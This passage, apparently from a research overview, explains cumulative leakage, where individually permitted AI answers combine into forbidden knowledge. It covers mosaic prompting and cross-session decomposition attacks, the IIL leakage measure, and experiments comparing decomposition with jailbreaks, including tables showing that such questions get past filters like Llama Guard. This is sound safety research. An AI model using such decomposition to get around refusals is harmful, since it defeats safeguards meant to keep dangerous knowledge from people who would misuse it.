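# Cumulative leakage of hazardous information through individually safe AI answers

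## The problem of inferring forbidden knowledge from permitted answers

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to prevent harmful use by training the models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering what users type and what the models write. These defences mostly judge one request or reply at a time, so a patient user can get around them by asking many permitted questions and combining the answers to reach a conclusion the model would have refused to state. Cumulative leakage is the information that the permitted answers together provide about that conclusion.

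The same problem arises in a harmless puzzle. A model holds a secret code, a whole number from 0 to 15, and the user considers every value equally likely. The provider's response policy is the rule, possibly with a random element, that determines the reply to each question. In this puzzle, the policy forbids any reply that states the code but allows yes/no questions about it.

Suppose the code is 11. The user first asks whether it is 8 or more, and the answer (yes) leaves the eight codes from 8 to 15. Asking whether it leaves a remainder of 4 or more when divided by 8 (no) cuts these to 8, 9, 10 and 11. Asking whether it leaves a remainder of 2 or more when divided by 4 (yes) leaves 10 and 11, and asking whether it is odd (yes) leaves only 11. The same four questions find any of the sixteen codes, because each answer gives one of the code's four binary digits. *Information theory and coding*,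 a set of lecture slides by Sutera (2019), teaches the method with a larger game from a textbook by David MacKay, in which six yes/no questions find any whole number from 0 to 63.

None of the four questions depends on the answer to another, so the user can ask them in any order or in four separate conversations. A filter that searches each reply for the code will find only "yes" or "no". Making the filter more accurate would not help, because it already classifies every reply correctly.

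### Two kinds of adversary

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) call a user who tries to infer a forbidden answer from permitted ones an inferential adversary. They contrast this user with the security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. They argue that existing safety tests cover the security adversary almost entirely to the exclusion of the inferential one. The typical case is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its own refusals. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful if the reply opens with a phrase of compliance or a second model rates the reply as harmful enough.

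In the formal definition, each question has a set of forbidden outputs, which both sides know. The adversary scores 1 if the reply is in that set and 0 otherwise. A model is secure if no reply to any question scores 1. The policy guarding the code is perfectly secure by this definition, even though the user has obtained the code.

The inferential adversary's score has no such threshold. This adversary starts with a prior, the probabilities that he or she gives to the possible answers before asking anything, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities after the replies have come in. The score (the next section gives the formula) depends on how far belief has moved towards the forbidden answer over the whole history of questions and replies, which Glukhov and colleagues call the knowledge pile. For the code the two ways of scoring come apart at the first answer:

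| Answers received | Codes still possible | Adversary's probability for the true code | Security adversary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

It is hard to say at which row the policy failed. Nobody would call the first answer a breach, but it doubled the probability of the true code, just as the fourth did.

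An inferential adversary needs no forbidden output at any point and can open a new conversation for every question. In some jailbreaks, the user starts with innocent requests and escalates over many turns until the model writes something it should not. Glukhov and colleagues still attribute these to security adversaries, because the attack aims at a forbidden output and a good enough output filter could stop it.

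This can happen outside puzzles because many questions have a "dual intent", meaning that people with good and bad purposes ask them in the same words. The main example in the 2025 paper is a swindler who wants to cheat elderly people. A model should refuse a request for help with that, but the swindler can also ask how to express empathy, as a trainee nurse or a nervous grandson might. The best reply is the same for all three. Neither the question nor the reply can be used to tell them apart, because they differ in what they will do with the answer and what else they have asked. Refusing everyone would protect few elderly people and frustrate many people with good purposes. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same work, had already rightly emphasized how such questions are combined, since advice on empathy is of little use to a swindler without other answers.

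### Where the idea came from

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made the argument in *LLM Censorship* in July 2023, before the leakage had been measured. They modelled a provider's filter as a function with a list of permissible texts. The function passes any text on the list through unchanged and replaces any other text with one from the list, such as a refusal. A complex text consists of parts and a structure that joins them, which they wrote as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *w* is the forbidden text, the *e*'s are its parts and *S* is the structure. Every part can be permissible even when the whole is not. If a user requests each part in a separate conversation, the filter has no access to the other parts or to *S*, so even a filter that handles each text correctly lets the whole through. They named this method mosaic prompting and credited Isaac Asimov with a similar idea. In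 one of his novels, several robots, each forbidden to harm humans, carry out innocent-looking steps that together poison a man.

Glukhov and colleagues also considered the extreme case of a filter that permits only two different replies. A user could still recover an entire forbidden text by getting the model to encode it as ones and zeros and report one digit per conversation. The secret code works the same way, with "yes" and "no" as the two replies. This extreme case was a weak practical threat in 2023, because it assumes that no filter blocks the instructions themselves and that the model encodes the text without mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to struggle with the encoding.

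Their more important concession is that the user must already know the structure *S* or find it out. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied all the parts of every forbidden text, but a user must already know the text to put the letters in the right order. The 2023 argument therefore proves too much, because it treats a letter of the alphabet and a useful fragment alike, as permissible parts of an impermissible whole, and provides no way to distinguish the part that helps from the one that does not.

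In the revised version, *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) asked for new definitions and for mechanisms that hold against adversaries with limited means. They acknowledged that the field might not want guarantees and might settle for empirical demonstrations of safety. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had meanwhile reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, they divided harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses malicious requests and a weaker one that does not. The capable model did the difficult but benign parts. The pair completed such tasks far more often than either model alone, and the capable model could contribute without producing a malicious output.

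The 2025 paper supplied the missing measure by scoring an answer according to how much it changes the adversary's beliefs. This let Glukhov and colleagues separate the useful fragment from the letter of the alphabet, which changes nothing, and test the idea on language models that break a question into parts. They borrowed the approach from privacy research. Researchers in that field had identified people in released datasets by combining them with other data, even though the data holders had removed the names and thought that was enough. Privacy researchers responded by limiting how much a release adds to an observer's knowledge, instead of checking whether it contains a name.

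### The mathematics of an answer

Measuring a change in belief takes four tools, all standard, and the secret code is enough to show each of them at work.

Bayes' rule turns a prior into a posterior. Write *c* for a possible code and *y* for a reply. Then

p(*c* | *y*) = p(*c*) × p(*y* | *c*) / p(*y*),

where p(*c*) is the prior, p(*y* | *c*) is the probability of getting that reply if the code is *c*, and p(*y*) is the probability of getting it at all. The user asks whether the code is 8 or more and hears "yes". For the code 11 the prior is 1/16, the chance of a "yes" is 1, and the overall chance of a "yes" is 1/2, so the posterior is (1/16 × 1) / (1/2) = 1/8. For the code 3 the chance of a "yes" is 0, and so is the posterior. The rule also copes with a policy that sometimes lies. If the policy gives the true answer three times in four and the false one otherwise, a "yes" lifts each code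 from 8 to 15 to a probability of 3/32 and lowers each of the others to 1/32. The user has ruled out nothing, but has learned something.

Entropy measures how uncertain somebody is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, argued for counting possibilities by their logarithm. His reason was partly convenience: two punched cards ought to hold twice as much as one, and logarithms add where the numbers of possibilities multiply. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, a word that he credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey. Sixteen equally likely codes make log₂ 16 = 4 bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, each counts according to its probability:

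H = −Σ p(*c*) log₂ p(*c*).

A user who already thinks there is a 50% chance that the code is 11, and considers the other fifteen values equally likely, has an entropy of about 2.95 bits instead of 4.

Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy that a reply brings. Asking whether the code is odd splits the sixteen values into two groups of eight, so either reply reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 3, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Asking whether the code is 11 gets a "yes" one time in sixteen, which leaves no uncertainty. The other fifteen times the reply is "no", which leaves fifteen codes and an entropy of log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. The average remaining entropy is 15/16 × 3.91, or about 3.66 bits, so the mutual information is only 0.34 bits. The second question looks more like a request for the secret, but on average it reveals about a third as much as the first. A filter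 that judged questions by how alarming they sound would rank these two in the wrong order. The policy that lies one time in four yields about 0.19 bits when it replies to a question that splits the values evenly.

An average can hide a disaster, though, and that is where Kullback–Leibler divergence comes in. It measures how far one particular reply has moved the posterior from the prior:

D = Σ p(*c* | *y*) log₂ [ p(*c* | *y*) / p(*c*) ].

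If the user asks whether the code is 11 and hears "yes", the probability of that code rises from 1/16 to 1, and the divergence is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. After a "no", the probability of each of the other fifteen codes rises from 1/16 to 1/15, and the divergence is about 0.09 bits. The average weighted by how often each reply occurs, 1/16 × 4 + 15/16 × 0.09, is again 0.34 bits, because mutual information is always the average divergence over the possible replies. Glukhov and colleagues write it in that form, as logarithms of posterior over prior averaged over what the policy may return. If prior and posterior were swapped, the divergence would become infinite as soon as a reply ruled out a single code.

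### What the provider has to choose

None of these numbers exists until the provider has settled some questions that mathematics cannot settle.

The provider must first decide what counts as forbidden. The 2025 definitions require a list of harmful questions and, for each one, a set of answers that the adversary must not come to believe. For the code, that set could contain only the number 11. But if the code opens a lock that allows two attempts, a shortlist of two is as good as the code, and the policy has failed after three answers, not four. Real hazards are much harder to specify. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) bases its monitoring problem on the premise that nobody can know the full set of harmful intents in advance, or give it to a monitor. If so, every measurement of leakage covers only the harms that somebody thought to list.

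The provider must also decide whose prior beliefs to use when measuring leakage. A newcomer who needs four answers to find the code learns one bit from asking whether it is odd. A user who already knows that it is odd learns nothing from that answer and needs only three others. How much a reply leaks therefore depends on who reads it, which the provider does not know. Glukhov and colleagues deal with this by specifying a set of priors and bounding the worst case among them. This is cautious, but the provider must still choose the set, and it may not cover an adversary who has one good clue.

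The number of answers also matters. A policy that permits at most one bit per answer allows every question in the opening example and so reveals the whole code. The 2025 definitions make the number of interactions, *k*, an explicit part of any safety claim, so a promise about one answer is different from a promise about fifty. Deployed systems often have no way to keep a promise about many answers. *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse spread over separate sessions, notes that many safety mechanisms keep no memory from one session to the next, while users keep everything they have gathered. A provider can fix part of this by keeping a tally for each account. But people can hold several accounts, and Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2024 that an adversary can also spread the questions over different publicly available models. If two companies' models both know the code, and each company cuts a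 user off after two answers, the user can still get the code by asking each model two questions.

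## Leakage as a change in the adversary's belief

Several formulas combine the adversary's prior and posterior probabilities for the forbidden answer into a single measure of leakage. By all of these measures, the four answers about the secret code together reveal it completely, but which of the four is responsible for the leakage depends on the measure.

### From accuracy to impermissible information leakage

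The simplest measure is the gain in accuracy, meaning how much more often the adversary's best guess is right after the replies than before. Glukhov and colleagues could have used accuracy alone, because they know the correct answers to their multiple-choice questions, but accuracy ignores confidence. On one of their biology questions, the small language model that played the adversary began with 10% probability on the correct option and 84% on a wrong one. After asking a larger model three narrower questions, it put 98.5% on the correct option. When a jailbreak was used on the same question instead, it reached only 80%. Both count as the same change in accuracy, from wrong to right, and a rise from 10% to 40% would not count at all if a wrong option stayed ahead.

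Comparing logarithms of the probabilities solves this. Write *a* for the forbidden answer and *h* for the history of questions and replies. The log-ratio is

log p(*a* | *h*) − log p(*a*) = log [ p(*a* | *h*) / p(*a*) ].

Information theorists call this measure pointwise mutual information because its average is the mutual information. Any doubling of the adversary's probability counts as one bit, whatever the starting probability.

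That last property is what Glukhov and colleagues object to. One adversary goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and another from 0.001 to 0.009. Both probabilities have grown ninefold, so both log-ratios are about 2.20 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits). Yet the first adversary is now probably right, while the second still gives the truth less than one chance in a hundred. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the posterior and call the result impermissible information leakage, or IIL:

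IIL = p(*a* | *h*) × log [ p(*a* | *h*) / p(*a*) ].

The first adversary now scores 0.9 × 2.20, or about 1.98 nats, and the second 0.009 × 2.20, or about 0.02. If the provider forbids several answers, the score is the sum of their terms. Expected IIL is the average score over the replies a policy might give, and Glukhov and colleagues want providers to bound it.

The argument from the two adversaries shows that the log-ratio needs a weight that grows with the final belief. The posterior is one such weight, but the posterior squared would also separate the two cases. The posterior is preferable because it makes IIL part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums the posterior-weighted log-ratios over all possible answers. IIL includes only the terms for the forbidden answers.

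### The secret code, one answer at a time

The user who finds the code 11 with four yes/no questions starts from a probability of 1/16, and each answer doubles it. After the first answer, IIL is 1/8 × log₂ 2 = 0.125 bits. After the second it is 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.5 bits, and so on:

| Answers received | Probability of the true code | Log-ratio (bits) | IIL (bits) | IIL added by the latest answer (bits) |
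|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

Every answer carries one bit, but the fourth accounts for 62.5% of the final IIL and the first for about 3%. Asking the questions in a different order would not change the column, since whichever answer came last would add 2.5 bits to the IIL.

Whether this is fair depends on what the user can do with a partial belief. Suppose the code opens a lock that allows one attempt. The user's chance of opening it rises from 1/16 to 1, and the last answer supplies 8/15 of that rise, or 53%. IIL comes close to this share, much closer than the log-ratio, which assigns 25% to every answer. If the lock allows two attempts, the fourth answer adds nothing, yet IIL still assigns it the largest share. If the lock allows any number of attempts, the first answer helps most, because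 it cuts the average number of tries from 8.5 to 4.5, while the fourth only cuts it from 1.5 to 1. Measures built on guessing start from calculations like these. IIL suits harms in which a person has to be right the first time, but is a poor measure when the person can easily test a shortlist.

Because IIL rises mostly with the last answers, it also warns late. A provider that stopped answering once IIL passed 1 bit would stop after the third answer, when only two codes were still possible.

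A cap on the final belief would act sooner. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, a set of slides on protecting personal data, proposes that a system reject a question if the answer would leave the attacker's belief in the actual secret at a probability above 0.15. (Because a rejection can itself be a clue, the system has to check the limit for every possible secret.) Applied to the code, the cap allows one answer, which takes the user's probability to 0.125, and blocks the next, which would take it to 0.25. But the cap doesn't account for the user's starting belief. Someone who started at 0.2 would get no answers, even to questions that would reveal nothing about the code. IIL, by contrast, counts only a change in belief against the model.

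This concern with change has its own odd results, as four moves show:

| Adversary's probability for the forbidden answer | Gain in probability | Log-ratio (nats) | IIL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.008 | 2.197 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.303 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.197 | 1.978 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

An increase in the adversary's belief from 0.9 to 1 has less than half the IIL of an increase from 0.01 to 0.1, although the two increases are nearly equal in size. For an adversary who will act only when certain, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose him, only the increase to 1 matters, so IIL ranks the two in the wrong order.

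The figure of 0.105 also assumes that the adversary reached 0.9 without the model's help. If the model had instead raised the adversary's belief from 0.01 to 0.9, IIL would already be 4.05 nats, and certainty would raise it to 4.61. The same last step would then add 0.56 nats, more than five times as much. So even for a given change in belief, the IIL an answer adds depends on how much of the earlier belief came from the model.

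### Confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose that the code is 11, but the model says it is 3 and the user believes it. The user has gone from sixteen possibilities to one, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 4 bits, the same as if the model had revealed the true code. Mutual information averages such divergences, so it includes the full 4 bits. IIL keeps only the term for 11, which is 0 by the usual convention because the user's probability for 11 has fallen to 0.

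Glukhov and colleagues departed from mutual information because a limit on it would treat an adversary's certainty about a permitted answer as a failure of the defence, when a provider has no cause to worry about that certainty. They are right. A swindler who becomes convinced that only honest friendship wins an old person's trust has learned a great deal, but nothing that needs preventing. A limit on mutual information would block such answers along with the harmful ones.

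However, IIL handles false beliefs less neatly than this suggests. Glukhov and colleagues define the adversary's score as never negative, but IIL falls below zero whenever the probability of the forbidden answer goes down. For an adversary who starts at 0.9, IIL reaches its lowest value, about −0.33 nats, when the probability has dropped to 0.33, and then climbs back to 0 as the probability approaches 0. An adversary who has been completely misled therefore scores higher than one who has only been confused. No single case of this kind is dangerous, but such cases distort averages.

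A wrong belief also doesn't have to last. The user who is sure of 3 will try it, find that the lock stays shut, and start again with one fewer value to try. Well before language models, computer security researchers studied how much a person learns from discovering a mistake.

### Beliefs that were wrong to begin with

Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2005), in *Belief in Information Flow*, studied programs that handle secret data and produce public output. Until then, researchers had mostly measured leakage as a reduction in the attacker's uncertainty, or entropy. Clarkson and colleagues argued that this measure fails when the attacker starts with a mistaken belief.

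Their example is a program that checks passwords. The password is A, B or C, and a usually reliable informant has told the attacker that it is A. The attacker gives A a probability of 0.98, and B and C 0.01 each, and then tries A. If the password is A, the attempt succeeds and the attacker becomes certain. If the password is C, the attempt fails, which leaves B and C at 0.5 each and raises the attacker's uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 0.16 bits to 1 bit. Measured as a reduction in uncertainty, the leakage is −0.84 bits, which the older approach would have interpreted as no leakage, even though the attacker has learned that the informant was wrong.

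Clarkson and colleagues instead measured accuracy, and did so more finely than by counting right guesses. They defined leakage as the amount by which an observation reduces the Kullback–Leibler distance between the attacker's belief and the truth. When the truth is a single value, this distance is minus the logarithm of the probability the attacker assigns to that value. The leakage is then the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior probability, the same quantity that Glukhov and colleagues started from. The successful attempt leaks log₂ (1/0.98), or 0.029 bits, and the failed one leaks log₂ (0.5/0.01), or 5.64 bits.

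The second number is larger than the two bits needed to store one of three passwords. Clarkson and colleagues explain that the attacker's belief was so wrong that correcting it took more information than the password contains. IIL halves the figure to 2.82 bits because the attacker still gives C only a 50% chance.

The same theory covers answers that make an adversary's belief less accurate. For example, suppose a program copies a secret binary digit to its output 99 times in 100 and flips it otherwise, and the adversary starts out considering both values equally likely. After a faithful copy, the adversary assigns the true value a probability of 0.99, a gain of 0.99 bits. After a flipped one, the adversary assigns it 0.01, a loss of 5.64 bits, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation. Entropy falls by the same 0.92 bits in both cases, so a measure of uncertainty does not distinguish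 them. Under IIL the loss shrinks to 0.06 bits, because it is multiplied by the small posterior. Misleading an adversary therefore barely reduces a provider's measured leakage under IIL. That bias seems sensible in a safety measure, although Glukhov and colleagues do not give this as a reason for it.

Random errors also reduce what an attacker can expect to learn. When Clarkson and colleagues made the password checker give the wrong answer one time in ten, the misinformed attacker's average gain fell from 5.64 bits to 2.34.

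The journal version, *Quantifying Information Flow with Beliefs* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2009), showed that a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, cannot misinform. The attacker rules out the values that could not have produced the output and redistributes their probability among the remaining values. These always include the true value, so it never becomes less probable. But the 2005 model assumes that the attacker knows the program's source code, and users of a language model have nothing like that knowledge. A language model that has learned a false claim and repeats it every time is deterministic but still misleads people who trust it.

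Clarkson and colleagues proved that the log-ratio gains from a series of observations add up to the gain from the whole series. After failing with A, the attacker tries B, fails again and then knows that the password is C. The second attempt leaks 1 bit, for a total of 6.64. IIL scores do not add up in this way. If a provider scored each of the four answers about the code against the user's belief just before it, it would record 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 bits. The total of 1.875 bits is less than half of the IIL of the whole conversation, which is 4 bits.

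An attacker may hold a wrong belief that nothing the program reveals will correct. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010), in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, describe a secret that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 and a program that reveals only whether it is in the lower pair or the upper pair. If the secret is 1 and an attacker believes it is even, she will conclude from "lower pair" that it is 0. Neither output can contradict her belief, because each pair contains an even number. Hamadou and colleagues therefore distinguish the prior that the attacker assumes, which determines her guess, from the real distribution of the secret, which determines how often that guess is right. In a later version, Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone had in mind attackers who gather side information from social networks, forums and blogs, much of which is inaccurate, misleading or out of date.

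### Whose prior belief to use

All of these measures need a prior, and changing the prior can change the leakage of a fixed answer more than changing the formula does. Suppose again that the code is 11 and the model says it is 8 or more. The table compares this hint with stating the code outright, for five users who start from different beliefs.

| User's belief beforehand | Prior for 11 | IIL of the hint (bits) | IIL of stating the code (bits) |
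|---|---|---|---|
| Novice: all sixteen codes equally likely | 1/16 | 0.125 | 4 |
| Searcher: has found out that it is 3, 7, 11 or 15 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expert: has narrowed it down to 3 or 11 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insider: knows that it is 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinformed user: 90% sure that it is 3, the rest equally likely | 1/150 | 0.53 | 7.23 |

The hint leaks eight times as much to the expert as to the novice, because it completes what the expert already knows. Stating the code leaks more to the novice. A provider that tests only with experts will therefore underestimate the danger of complete answers. Testing only with novices is a more serious mistake here, because the provider will underestimate the danger of partial answers, and cumulative leakage consists of partial answers.

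Testing against the worst prior in a set, as Glukhov and colleagues propose, covers both columns only if the provider chooses the set carefully. The IIL of stating the true code grows without limit as the prior for that code shrinks. If the set included people who were almost certain of a wrong code, any policy that might reveal the right one would look arbitrarily bad. Clarkson and colleagues address a similar problem by requiring every possibility to keep at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have in an even distribution. With a fraction of one tenth, every code would have a probability of at least 1/160. This rule keeps the IIL finite, but where to set the fraction is a matter of judgement. General results also show how little anyone can guarantee without assuming limits on what the adversary already knows.

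*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much language models help beginners compared with a baseline of internet access alone. It gave difficult biology questions to 57 people without a background in the subject, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, they beat experts who had the internet but no models, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study had no group of experts with models, so it does not show how much models would help someone who already knows most of the answer. Written answers are also an imperfect guide to practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, found no improvement in its main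 outcome, though few participants in either group achieved it.

The internet-only group is a somewhat artificial baseline, because Zhang and colleagues had to keep its members away from the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The group therefore represents people who use a search engine but avoid AI. It is the right baseline for measuring what language models as a whole have added. A company that wants to know what its own model adds should compare it with everything else a person can use, including other companies' models. An answer that three rival models would also have given can leak a lot relative to the first baseline and almost nothing relative to the second.

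A weaker model is the cheapest baseline. Researchers can read its prior and posterior directly, as the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, whereas a human participant would have to estimate them. Glukhov and colleagues used three small open models as the adversary. They found large differences between them, and warn that the models are hard to compare because they start with different probabilities and abilities. Such results also go out of date. As open models improve, their priors rise, and the measured leakage of the same replies from the same large model will change.

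Researchers can at least state what their adversary knows. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), which studies how harmless outputs reveal a hidden property of a model's private context, does this well. Its adversary knows which model is in use and what kinds of context to expect, and can practise on a public copy of the model before asking the system that holds the secret a fixed number of questions. The adversary sees only the text of the replies, not the model's probabilities, so the measured leakage is a lower limit on what an adversary with more access could learn.

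Two people with the same prior may still learn different things from the same reply. Suppose the model gives the code as "once", the Spanish word for eleven. A user who reads Spanish gets all four bits, and one who does not may get none. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by specifying which prediction methods an observer can use. It defines usable information as the best average log-probability score those methods can reach with the message, minus the best they can reach without it. If the observer can use any method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with its subject as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a person who cannot decrypt it. Usable information is never negative on average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026)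 notes that it can be negative for a single message, when the observer would have predicted better by ignoring it.

In ordinary information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it carries about its subject, but it can increase how much of that information is usable, as decryption and translation do. An adversary who has saved a model's replies can therefore learn more from them later by using a better program to read them, without asking the model anything further.

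## Leakage measured in experiments with language models

To measure leakage in a real model, researchers need questions with known answers and an adversary whose beliefs they can read before and after the replies. Glukhov and colleagues drew questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept only those that at least one of two filter models flagged as unsafe, which left 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. A provider using both filters would have blocked all 744 if a user had asked them directly.

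One of three small open models acted as the adversary and could ask a larger model at most six questions. Of the four larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had ordinary safety training, a third had extra training in refusal, and the fourth was a version of Llama that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Filters checked every question and reply, and the adversary received nothing if a filter flagged either one. For comparison, the same small models used PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method in which one model keeps revising a prompt until it judges that the reply answers the question.

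Both methods moved the adversary's belief towards the correct option despite the filters. Combining permitted answers moved it further on average, corrected more wrong answers and triggered the filters less often. The averages appear only in charts, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state. In the biology example where the adversary's probability for the correct option rose from 10% to 98.5%, the IIL is 0.985 × log₂ 9.85, or about 3.25 bits. The jailbreak reached 80%, which gives 2.4 bits, and certainty in the correct option would have given 3.32 bits. This example is a hand-picked success, so it does not show how often the method works this well.

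The averages also depend on which questions Glukhov and colleagues included. They left out those on which the adversary already gave one option a probability of about 97% or more. The adversary was usually right about these and had little to learn, so leaving them out raises the average gain. But it also removes the questions on which the adversary was almost certain of a wrong option, and correcting those would have produced the highest scores.

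The multiple-choice format matters more. A person with no idea which of four options is correct lacks only two bits of information, half as much as someone looking for the sixteen-value code. (The example exceeds two bits because the adversary initially favoured a wrong option.) Real tasks don't come with a list of four answers that is sure to include the right one. The experiment therefore measures help with recognising an answer, which is easier than producing one.

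### Where combining answers failed

The method worked less well in chemistry and computer security than in biology. Many of the computer security questions concern a specific piece of code, and the small models often asked about the code without including it. In one example, the larger model could not usefully answer any of the six questions because it had not been given the program. A more capable adversary would not make this mistake, so the weak result is poor evidence that computer security is safe from this kind of leakage.

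The chemistry failures are more informative. Many of those questions ask for a single fact that can't be worked out from other facts, and the adversary sometimes just repeated the original question. Combining answers helps much more when a conclusion follows from several pieces of knowledge than when it depends on only one.

The larger models' knowledge probably also affected leakage, since a model cannot leak information it lacks. On the full WMDP test, Llama 3.1 70B scored 81.9% in biology, 63.7% in chemistry and 56.2% in computer security. Glukhov and colleagues tried to explain the differences between subjects by question difficulty, which they estimated from the adversary's initial uncertainty. Biology remained an outlier, and they suggested that the larger model's accuracy may have contributed.

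The results for the unlearned model do not fit this explanation neatly. Unlearning cut Llama's biology score to 44.2% and its computer security score to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and somewhat reduced its general ability. Yet the method worked about as well against it. The model could apparently still supply useful parts of the answers to questions it now got wrong. This is a weak test of unlearning, though, because Glukhov and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the procedure for this model.

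### Help compared with a weak unaligned model

Domain experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. They also found that asking a strong model narrower questions gives worse results than asking such a question directly, when the model is willing to answer it. If so, the filters that Glukhov and colleagues added were the main obstacle in their earlier experiment. Their results show that leakage past a filter can be measured, but provide much less evidence about whether dangerous knowledge leaks.

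Brown and colleagues built a harder test. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more harmful ones and kept a question only if it passed three checks. Three strong models had to agree on the answer, a safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question, and weak models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 in biology and 15 in computer security. Ten models' scores on the new biology questions correlated closely with their general biology ability (a rank correlation of 0.94), while their scores on WMDP's biology questions hardly did (0.11).

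Their measure, misuse uplift, is a difference between two success rates:

Δ(*T*) = r_attack(*T*) − r_weak(*T*).

Here *T* is the set of questions, r_attack is the share that the adversary answers correctly with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards answers correctly alone. Unlike IIL, uplift ignores how confident the adversary is, but readers can understand it without knowing what a nat is.

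The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which did about as well as guessing. With at most twelve calls to the strong model for each biology question, the success rates were:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Permitted answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
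| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The last column comes from an improved version of the method. GPT-5 resisted both direct questions and jailbreaks, but its answers still raised the weak model's score to about twice what guessing would produce. It answered 48.3% of the narrower questions and only about 1% of the original ones. Training a model to resist jailbreaks therefore leaves much of this problem unsolved. Jailbreaks did better than the method with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the harmful questions when asked directly.

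The narrower questions were also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, a filter model, could distinguish questions derived from their harmful set from those derived from WMDP. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training the filter on examples raised the scores to 0.76 for the narrower questions and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts.

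The uplift changes when the adversary starts with a better model. Qwen3-235B, an open model, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly both alone and with help from GPT-5, an uplift of zero, plus or minus 6 percentage points. With help from Gemini 2.5, it answered 85% correctly. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78% with GPT-5 and to 88% with Gemini. Llama 3.1 405B gained far more, 37 points with GPT-5 and 47 with Gemini, but it had scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused many questions. An adversary could use a version with the refusals removed, so those two gains overstate what the strong models added.

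The zero for Qwen3-235B may be too low. Brown and colleagues put less work into these runs and expect that better tuning would raise the results. A Qwen3 model was also one of the three whose agreement defined the correct answers, which may have favoured the baseline. Even so, an adversary who already has a good open model has less to gain.

The test has other weaknesses. It uses questions chosen because weak models get them wrong, so r_weak was bound to be low. Agreement between three models is only a proxy for a correct answer, since all three can make the same mistake. With 50 questions, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. The lead over jailbreaks on GPT-5 is far larger than that, but the gaps on the two Claude models could be due to chance.

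### Larger models and more useful fragments

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, held the adversary fixed and changed only the model that supplied the answers. They used 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of twelve domains. The adversary, a 14-billion-parameter model with its refusals removed, turned each aim into five neutral questions and later combined the replies. The eight answering models were three sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2. Four language models then judged pairs of combined answers without knowing their source and picked the more helpful one in each pair. An answering model won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its answer.

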